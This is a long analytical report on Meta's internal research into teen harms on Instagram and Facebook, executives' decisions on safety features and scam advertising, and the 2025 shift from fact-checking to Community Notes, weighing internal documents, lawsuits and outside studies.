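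In March 2020 Facebook's researchers told colleagues that, by the girls' own account, Instagram added to the distress of 32 percent of teenage girls at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. This is so close to the 2019 result that it may be the same finding, so counting it as a second study would be rash.

Larger internal surveys appear in a brief that the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025) published on behalf of school districts suing Meta and other companies. The brief argues one side's case, and the lawyers chose what to quote. In one survey of more than 50,000 people, 34 percent of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect on Instagram, compared with 23 percent of all users. Nearly half the girls often or always compared their looks with other people's. In a survey of 100,000 people, about one in ten users of all ages often or always felt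 worse after comparing themselves with others on Instagram. These samples are big enough to mostly resolve the complaint about small numbers, but they don't show that Instagram caused the feelings.

Instagram got better evidence of cause from an experiment that hid the number of likes on posts. According to the brief, hiding them reduced how often both teenagers and adults compared their likes with other people's. The experiment shows that a design choice can change how people compare themselves, though it doesn't show an effect on depression.

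In 2023, staff also began following 4,000 American teenagers over a school year to study whether they could control their social media use. Early results showed that 28 percent had trouble limiting their time when they wanted to. The plaintiffs say the study "confirmed that parents and family circumstances are not to blame" because neither family income nor parental supervision predicted the problem. That goes too far, because ruling out a few family factors does not show that the app is responsible.

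Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes another internal study, in which teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw significantly more posts that displayed or judged bodies, or that related to disordered eating. The posts may have made them feel worse, or they may have already felt bad and lingered on such posts, which led the ranking to show them more. If both happened, each would have reinforced the other.

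### Unwanted sexual advances and contact from strangers

The 2021 survey of bad experiences on Instagram was much larger than the 2019 study. It is closely tied to Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had led safety work at Facebook and later returned as a consultant. He testified to the Senate in November 2023. Almost 240,000 users took part in the survey between 27 June and 8 July, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. In a report that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) said it had asked each person whether each of five problems, picked at random from a list of 22, had happened in the past seven days.

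About 54 percent of respondents aged 13 to 15 reported at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. The list included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so this is not a rate of serious harm, and the results for individual experiences are more useful. In that age group, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while 14.4 percent of boys and 8.6 percent of girls had been bullied. Béjar told the Senate that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

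Among users of all ages who reported such advances, 93.8 percent said the advances came from strangers, and 68.6 percent said they received them in direct messages. In *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023), Meta's spokesman Andy Stone objects that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define "unwanted advances" precisely. The survey also didn't ask how old the sender was, so the figure combines clumsy flirting between teenagers with advances from adults looking for victims. But self-report is a better method here than in the body image study, because a girl can more easily tell whether a stranger sent her a sexual message this week than what Instagram has done to her self-esteem over two years.

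The survey also included a holdout group that had not received some of Instagram's recent safety and well-being changes. People who had the changes reported less exposure to disturbing violence and less difficulty posting, but more worry about privacy. None of the other differences was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against the company's safety work as a whole, because the comparison covers only about half a year of changes.

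Meta's account suggestions could also introduce adults to children. According to a 2023 internal document cited by Lieff Cabraser, Instagram's suggestions had recommended nearly two million minors to adult "groomers" in three months, and 22 percent of those recommendations led to a request to follow the child. In a 2022 audit, staff found that the same feature had recommended 1.4 million accounts of possible offenders to teenagers in one day. On Facebook, staff attributed 80 percent of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the "People You May Know" feature.

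These figures come from internal documents quoted by opposing lawyers, and Meta has called the allegations in the case cherry-picked. The word "groomers" can also mislead, because Meta's systems flag accounts for suspicious behaviour, and some of the adults they flag will have done nothing wrong. A recommendation is not abuse, and most did not lead to a request. Still, causation is much clearer here than with depression. If an app suggests a child's account to a stranger who then contacts the child through it, the app has helped cause the contact, even if some of these strangers would otherwise have found a child on another app.

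### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that could have improved on its mental health surveys. It planned to work with the survey firm Nielsen to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them would probably come from quitting. The team internally described its design as "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

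In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Facebook then ended the project. Stone wrote on social media that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Fast Company quoted him as saying that the result did not show "anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

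Participants' expectations could have affected the results of Facebook's study. This is a real weakness, and outside experiments share it because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook. A better study could record what participants expect beforehand and check whether only those who expected to feel better did. Some Facebook staff doubted that expectations explained everything. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

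Mercury's published result is evidence that a short break from Facebook made some users feel better, which larger studies have since found too. Critics sometimes cite Mercury as proof that Meta knew Instagram was harming teenagers, but the published result is about Facebook, and the plaintiffs' brief omits the participants' ages, their number and the size of the improvement.

### What outside studies can show

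Most outside research measures correlations, and a correlation between heavy use and depression has at least three possible explanations. Social media may make teenagers depressed, depressed teenagers may turn to social media, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

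The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge objected that this average mixed social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for 4 percent of the differences, ten times as much, though still a small share. An expert for the school districts cites a study in which teenagers who spent three to six hours a day on social media had a 60 percent higher risk of later problems such as anxiety and depression. If 10 percent of light users had such problems (an invented figure), 16 percent of these heavy users would. This result is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish that social media caused the problems.

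Studies that follow the same children for years can at least show which change came first. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. In a study of about 25,000 English pupils reported in January 2026, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Large studies of similar design can disagree like this when the effect is small or depends on what children do online rather than how long they spend there.

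Deactivation experiments test cause more directly. Researchers usually report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with Meta's cooperation, and they published the results in 2025. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.041, compared with people who left for only one week. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the population to just above 52 percent of it. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25, but all the participants were adults.

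Ferguson (2024) combined 27 social media experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed one-day breaks from social media, during which heavy users may feel withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which more often helped.

These experiments also cannot test Haidt's main idea, that social media harms teenagers as a group. A girl who quits Instagram alone still has friends who socialize there, so quitting may isolate her even if all of them would be happier without it. A natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control give some groups access before others, can capture such effects. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's expansion from one American college to another, starting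 in 2004. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. However, the students were older than the teenagers in question, and Facebook then had no recommended videos and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

### Haidt, Odgers and the size of the effect

Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. He points out that depression rose in several countries around the same time, and more among girls, who use social media more than boys do. He also suggests ways the technology could cause depression, such as by reducing sleep and time with friends in person.

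Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in Nature and called its central claim "not supported by science". She argued that researchers had looked hard for large effects and mostly found small ones or none, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media differently. In 2021, after Haugen's leak, she told Michigan Public that decades of large studies of young people and media had produced "mostly null" results.

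The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine came closer to Odgers's view in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023). Their committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. But it described both harms and benefits, and did not declare the services safe. It asked for design standards and better access to companies' data.

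A rough calculation offers support to both sides. About 8 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2010, and 20.8 percent did in 2021. If the college result, a shift of 0.085 standard deviations, applied to them, and mental health follows a bell curve, the rate would rise from 8 percent to about 9.3 percent. The actual rise would require a shift of about 0.59, seven times as large. On these assumptions social media explains only a small part of the increase, as Odgers would expect. But 1.3 percent of roughly 25 million teenagers is more than 300,000 people, enough to justify concern. Haidt would add that today's apps are more absorbing than the Facebook of 2004 and reach children at a more sensitive age, and no experiment has yet tested that properly.

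Meta now points out that the rate of major depressive episodes fell to 15.4 percent by 2024 even though teenagers' use of social media held steady or rose. This evidence has the same weakness as Haidt's graphs, which show the opposite trend. Many things changed between 2021 and 2024, including the end of pandemic restrictions, so depression could have fallen even if social media was still making some teenagers worse.

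Neither side's averages can show what happened to a particular child. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta negligent in March 2026 considered one young woman's history rather than the app's average effect on teenagers.

### What Meta knew

By the end of 2019 Meta knew that many teenage girls blamed Instagram for making them feel worse about their bodies, and its own researchers believed them enough to write that "we make" the problem worse. By the autumn of 2020 it also had experimental results suggesting that a break from Facebook improved people's mood. It is fair to say that Meta had serious warning of a risk to mental health and stopped a study from which it could have learned more, but it did not have proof that Instagram was causing depression among teenagers. Nobody had that proof, and the average effects researchers have measured since are small.

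Even so, one of Facebook's answers to the Senate is hard to defend. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if greater use by teenage girls had "any correlation" with signs of depression, and according to the plaintiffs' brief it answered "No". A correlation is much easier to establish than a cause, and Facebook had the means to look for one. In 2018 it had already matched a survey of 20,000 American users with records of their activity on the service.

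Meta also has an argument for keeping such research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reported that one of the company's senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that published studies would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". He has some support, since many people repeated the "one in three" figure from the slide as if it covered all teenage girls. But Facebook published the denominator only after the leak, and outside scientists could have examined the study's flaws in 2019 if they had been able to read it.

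The evidence is much clearer on what Meta knew about contact harm. By the autumn of 2021 it had a survey in which about one in eight of its youngest users reported unwanted sexual advances within a week, mostly through a channel that Meta ran and could restrict. If the documents in the brief are authentic and quoted fairly, Meta also knew by 2022 that its software was suggesting possible offenders to teenagers. Meta could know this was dangerous without settling the argument between Haidt and Odgers.

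## How Meta's leaders acted on internal warnings

Before Meta launched a safety feature, it usually worked out what the feature would cost in users, time spent or advertising revenue. Internal documents from recent court cases describe proposals going through roughly these steps:

1. Researchers find a problem, for example through a survey or interviews.
2. A safety or well-being team proposes a change to the product.
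3. Data scientists or the growth team, which tries to increase the number of users, test or forecast the effect on use and revenue.
4. Executives decide whether to launch the change, and whether users get it automatically or have to switch it on.

Defaults matter because few people change their settings. In 2021 Instagram launched "Take a Break", which reminds people to stop after 20 minutes, as an option that users had to find and turn on. Only 0.45 percent did. The feature's team had wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users, but leaders refused because they thought Meta would look bad if it later withdrew the feature.

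These figures, and many of those below, come from the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which argues only their side. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later refused to decide one district's case in the companies' favour without a trial. The ruling means a jury could reasonably side with the district, but it doesn't establish that the brief's account is correct.

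### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitated the effects of plastic surgery. It consulted 18 outside experts, and according to the plaintiffs' brief a large majority recommended prohibiting the filters. Education Week (2026) reported that a lawyer at the Los Angeles trial said all 18 had raised concerns.

*Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (Reuters, 2026) describes emails shown at that trial. In them, the policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls. Clegg warned that people would "rightly" accuse Meta of putting growth over responsibility if it lifted the ban. Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to allow the filters but stop recommending them, an option the emails described as "a notable well-being risk" with less impact on growth.

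Zuckerberg chose that option in May 2020. Filters that openly promoted plastic surgery remained banned. Staff had expected a full ban to hurt growth because some users would go elsewhere, though the brief gives no figure. One executive told Zuckerberg the decision was wrong. The executive mentioned a teenage daughter who had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

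In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg said he cared about not restricting how people express themselves and had seen no "clear evidence" that the filters would be harmful, Fortune (2026) reported. Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that Instagram was trying to be safe but also to "censor as little as possible", according to PBS. Free expression is a serious reason to allow the filters, especially for adults, and the evidence of harm was mostly expert opinion and correlations. But a ban was already in place, and three teams had asked only to keep it while they looked for better evidence. Zuckerberg lifted it before they had done so, which exposed teenage girls, who used the filters most, to the possible harm.

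### Private accounts for teenagers

In autumn 2019, Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact. Almost all the interviewees thought younger users should start with private accounts, whose posts only approved followers can see. The lead researcher recommended making private accounts the default for all teenagers and limiting strangers' ability to tag them or add them to group messages.

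The growth team forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if accounts were private by default, and in April 2020 leaders decided against any new defaults. According to the plaintiffs' brief, they then asked the researchers for a story to frame that decision. The researchers wrote that stricter defaults would keep new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. This is a reasonable concern for a social network, but the same researchers privately thought the company should "man up and default people".

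When the proposal came up again that August, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team objected, forecasting a loss of 2.2 percent of daily teenage users within five years. Instagram did not launch it that year.

Staff had estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The plaintiffs multiply this by 365 to get 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors" during the year of delay. But elsewhere their brief describes the 5.4 million only as unwanted interactions, so some may have been between teenagers.

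In 2021 Instagram began making accounts private by default for new users under 16, and announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. But in February 2022 staff discovered that half of the message requests teenagers received still came from adults, partly because the block did not cover senders whose age the software could not predict. Instagram did not make existing teenage accounts private by default until late 2024, about five years after its researcher had recommended this.

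### Hidden like counts

Staff had unusually good evidence for hiding like counts on posts, since their own experiment showed that it reduced how often people compared themselves with others. One employee called it a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone. But tests in early 2020 also showed a 1 percent drop in advertising revenue and a 0.29 percent drop in time spent. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not counting likes, but that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive.

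Instagram shelved the plan to hide likes by default and in 2021 offered hidden likes as an option. Over the next few years, fewer than 4 percent of its young users turned the option on. Meta said publicly in 2021 that some people had found hidden likes helpful and others had found them annoying, so it was giving everyone a choice. That was probably true, but Meta didn't mention the revenue. It could also have given people a choice by hiding likes by default and letting them switch likes back on.

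The decision discouraged people who worked on well-being. One wrote that if Instagram couldn't launch this change, with so much research behind it, they doubted it could launch any broad change to improve well-being.

### Seventeen strikes, and the requests for staff

According to the plaintiffs' brief, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that Meta would suspend an account involved in sex trafficking only at its 17th violation "for prostitution and sexual solicitation". She called this a very high threshold by industry standards. The plaintiffs also cite an internal document that calls the area "severely under-resourced".

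The rule is hard to defend, but the brief doesn't show who set the threshold, when they set it, or whether anyone estimated the downsides of lowering it. Solicitation is also broader than trafficking because it includes adults who sell sex without coercion. Meta has since said it immediately removes accounts for sex trafficking.

According to Jayakumar, Instagram had no dedicated way to report child sexual abuse material in March 2020, although users could report spam or the promotion of firearms. She said she raised this several times, and colleagues told her that a reporting option would take too much work to build and would create reports that someone had to review. She disagreed that building it would take too much work, but accepted that reviewing the reports would take significant effort.

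Zuckerberg himself also received requests for more staff. In 2017 Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom asked him for more engineers to work on safety. Zuckerberg supported the projects but said he probably couldn't spare 13 engineers soon, because Facebook had more extreme problems. In April 2019 he received an email, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) attributes to David Ginsberg, requesting 24 more people to work on well-being. Mosseri replied that he did not see Instagram funding this any time soon, and the team didn't get them.

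Instagram's well-being team told Clegg and a colleague that Meta was underinvesting in problems such as bullying and compulsive use, according to Silicon Republic. In August 2021, Clegg took the concern to Zuckerberg and asked for 45 more employees, but did not get them. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024) reports that Zuckerberg rejected the request, while the plaintiffs say he never replied, even when Clegg sent a smaller version in November.

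Forty-five people at $500,000 a year each (an invented figure) would have cost $22.5 million, about what Meta took in every two hours in 2021. Money was very unlikely to have been the obstacle. Zuckerberg gave a likelier reason in a text message that autumn, writing that he would not call child safety his main focus when he was more focused on other areas, "like building the metaverse". A chief executive can reasonably have other priorities, but he can also delegate, and his head of global affairs was telling him that the work was understaffed.

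### Scam advertising

In most of these cases, outsiders have to infer how Meta weighed safety against money, but for fraudulent advertisements, Meta recorded part of that tradeoff in internal documents. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its services showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, which made their advertisements less competitive but also earned Meta more from each one it sold.

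If the software's estimates are accurate, of 100 advertisers it rates as 90 percent certain to be frauds, about 90 are frauds and 10 are honest. Meta's rule let all 100 keep advertising. The company faces the same tradeoff when it deletes hate speech, where a high threshold protects innocent speakers. But in advertising, a high threshold also protects Meta's income, and an honest business that Meta blocks by mistake can appeal or prove its identity.

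In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking measures that would lose the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. That was less than 4 percent of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning in six months from only the scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. According to another document, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

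Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the 10.1 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected one. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. This fits poorly with an email in which the manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other banned advertising to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

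Meta's work in China shows that it could reduce banned advertising faster. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut such advertising from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue. According to an internal document, Meta then asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Even if that is what Zuckerberg meant, Meta stopped using a method that was working, and in February 2025 its managers decided to permanently tolerate a higher rate of abuse from China.

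### Research after the leak

After the Journal's first articles in September 2021, Zuckerberg questioned whether Meta should study its own harms so much. In an email quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such things. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*, executives considered outsourcing sensitive research or disbanding some teams, but leaned towards centralising the research. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

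Zuckerberg had correctly noticed that research into harm creates documents that journalists and plaintiffs can use against the company. But doing less research in response also makes it harder for staff to find and fix problems.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said Meta made the researchers delete the evidence. Meta called the claims nonsense built on selectively leaked documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. It pointed out that privacy law requires companies that collect young children's data without a parent's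 consent to delete it. That could explain deleting a recording, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous note of what the boy had said.

A month later a judge in the District of Columbia, Yvonne Williams, ruled that Meta could not keep certain exchanges between its lawyers and researchers confidential. Courts normally keep legal advice confidential, but not when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. Williams found enough evidence for that exception, because the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce Meta's liability. Meta replied that these were routine discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. The ruling determined which documents the District could use in its own lawsuit but did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud.

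Meta continued to study teenagers, and in 2023 it began following a group of them over a school year. The charge that lawyers influenced what researchers studied and wrote down is more credible than the charge that Meta stopped this research. If lawyers did have that influence, Meta's files from after 2021 may contain fewer warnings than its staff would otherwise have written, and a lack of alarming memos from those years would be poor evidence that the products had become safer.

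### Changes that Meta made despite the cost

Meta's leaders did approve some costly proposals. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos, and that changes like this had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. That year Facebook also began requiring political advertisers to prove their identity, after Russian accounts had posed as Americans in the 2016 election.

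The most important recent example is Teen Accounts, which Instagram announced in September 2024. It automatically places teenagers in stricter settings, which allow only people they follow or are already connected to to message them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta said in April 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Only 0.38 percent of young Instagram users enrolled in the app's optional parental supervision between late 2023 and early 2025. The new default therefore reached far more teenagers than Instagram's earlier tools.

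Teen Accounts can't protect teenagers whom Instagram takes for adults, though, and Meta has estimated internally that at least 30 to 40 percent of teenagers were registered as over 18. Meta also had reasons besides safety for introducing them. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites an internal document that describes such tools as part of a "public affairs strategy" to win over parents. This doesn't make the settings less protective, but it suggests that Meta might not have introduced them when it did if parents and politicians had been less angry.

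Neither the loss of use nor the strength of the evidence explains which proposals succeeded. Hidden likes had some of the best evidence, and its recorded loss was 0.29 percent of a person's daily use. A two-minute loss would be that small only for someone who spends about 12 hours a day on the service.

A better explanation is that Meta made costly changes only when Zuckerberg supported them or outside pressure was strong. He wanted less passive video in the feed and believed this would strengthen the business in the long run. Five teams supported making accounts private by default in 2020, but the proposal still failed. When Instagram adopted a limited version the next year, one employee wrote that the purpose was to look good to regulators who might block a planned Instagram for children under 13. Meta introduced Teen Accounts after dozens of states had sued it.

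This explanation relies on few cases, and most come from people suing Meta, who had no reason to look for changes Meta made quietly at its own expense. Meta may also have learned from experience. Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that Meta's policies "evolve all the time", and evidence of harm grew along with the pressure. But Meta already had the main evidence on private accounts in 2020.

Zuckerberg and Mosseri both argue that safety and profit coincide in the long run. At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg said that people eventually leave a community where they don't feel safe, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). He may be right. In a 2023 Instagram survey cited in the court's order, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. But a test that lasts a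 few weeks measures the immediate loss of usage and revenue from a safety feature, and misses the users the feature would keep from leaving years later. If executives rely on such tests, they will tend to reject some safety features that would eventually pay for themselves.

Meta's policy on verifying advertisers shows the effect of outside pressure most clearly. Horwitz reported that Meta estimated verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent, and that it decided to do it only where the law required. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced, and said verification was "not a silver bullet". In Taiwan, regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the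 deadline.

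## The January 2025 cut in fact-checking and content moderation

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump began his second term, Meta announced that it would moderate Facebook, Instagram and Threads less strictly. There were four main changes:

1. Meta would end its partnerships with independent fact-checkers in the United States.
2. Users would add corrections and background to posts themselves, through a new feature called Community Notes.
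3. Meta would loosen its rules on hateful conduct and lift restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender.
4. Its software would concentrate on finding illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations, Meta would rely more on users' reports.

Zuckerberg admitted that the cut would probably mean more "bad stuff" on Meta's services, according to Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system*.

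### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

Meta began the fact-checking programme in 2016. LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, explains that certified organisations rate suspect posts against the evidence. Meta may then show a post to fewer people, add context, or notify those who shared it, but it does not delete the post because of the rating. Opinions and politicians' speech are exempt. The programme never had enough staff to cover most suspect posts. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* repeats the Board's earlier finding that fact-checkers never got to the overwhelming majority of the posts in their queues.

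Community Notes leaves the judgement to volunteers. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the process:

1. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters on a public post and links to a source. Contributors must be adults with an account in good standing that is more than six months old.
2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful". Their ratings count only once they have rated ten notes.
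3. Software looks for agreement among contributors who have usually disagreed in the past.
4. If there is enough agreement, the note appears under the post. Meta also notifies some of the people who had already shared it or commented on it.
5. For two weeks, new ratings can make the note disappear or reappear. After that its status is fixed.

A simple majority is therefore not enough. Suppose the contributors fall into two camps that usually rate notes in opposite ways. A note with 90 "helpful" ratings from one camp and 10 "not helpful" ratings from the other could fail, while a note with 30 "helpful" ratings from each could pass. (These numbers are invented, and Meta says it can't give an exact threshold.)

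Meta built the system on X's open-source algorithm. The software identifies the camps only from past ratings, without any information about people's politics. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in a country split mainly over a football star, the software would look for agreement between his fans and his critics, even if the country's serious conflicts were about something else.

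Notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checks could not. But a note doesn't reduce a post's reach or lead to a penalty for the person who posted it.

### The evidence of wrongful removals

Meta mainly argued that it had been removing too many harmless posts. In December 2024 it removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Outside evidence of the problem comes from Buckley (2025), who reported for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that abortion advocates repeatedly had posts taken down. Trump's supporters were unlikely to have had these advocates in mind when they complained of censorship, which suggests that the problem was real and not confined to one side of politics.

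Those mistakes were a good reason to require more certainty before deleting a post, but a much weaker reason to end fact-checking, since a fact-checker's rating did not delete anything. Meta argued that the fact-checkers were biased. It expected Community Notes to be less biased and eventually to operate on a larger scale, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta plans to test Community Notes using an algorithm from X*.

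### The political timing

Many people suspected that Meta was trying to please the new president. Zuckerberg himself cited the political environment after Trump's victory, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025). *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported that Meta's executives had moved quickly since the election to repair relations with conservatives. Trump said he was pleased with the announcement.

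Meta also seems to have decided in a hurry. A journalist quoted in *Meta threads community notes leaks* said Community Notes "was not on the product roadmap before this week". Meta did not consult its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*.

Zuckerberg may still have believed in the change. In Tech Policy Press' *Embracing expression at Meta requires changes that transcend politics*, a former member of Meta's content policy team accepted that politics played a part but noted that Zuckerberg had praised free expression in a 2019 speech. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that before Zuckerberg ended the fact-checking system, he had weakened it by stopping Meta from limiting the reach of posts still waiting for a fact-check.

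These explanations are compatible, since Zuckerberg could have wanted looser rules for years and acted when the political rewards were greatest. But his long-held views don't explain the haste. If Meta had planned the change for its own sake, it would probably have had a replacement for the fact-checkers ready.

### Fewer mistakes, and fewer removals

Meta reported that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It had switched off some inaccurate automated systems, made others require more certainty, and sometimes added layers of review. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

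Meta's worldwide content removals also fell, from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. Almost half of that drop was in spam removals on Facebook. Facebook acted on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). It had taken down about eight times as many in the last quarter of 2020.

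SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that removing fewer posts naturally leads to fewer mistakes. That explains part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. If 15 of every 100 removals used to be wrong, and removals then fell by a third while mistakes fell by half, the share that were wrong would fall to about 11 in 100.

Meta's later figures are consistent with a modest improvement like this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at about 91 and 92 percent by the middle of 2026. The comparison with December 2024 is rough, because the December estimate left out large-scale spam attacks. Meta had also begun using large language models to check posts, which may account for some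 of the gain. Even so, Meta wrongly removed about 53 million pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, going by the counts in Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

### More violent content

Meta's most useful published measure of what it now misses is prevalence, the estimated share of views that are of violating content. For bullying on Facebook, prevalence rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07 percent in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025. That was still no higher than in mid-2022, when *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) put it at 0.08–0.09 percent. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples.

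Violent and graphic content increased much more:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

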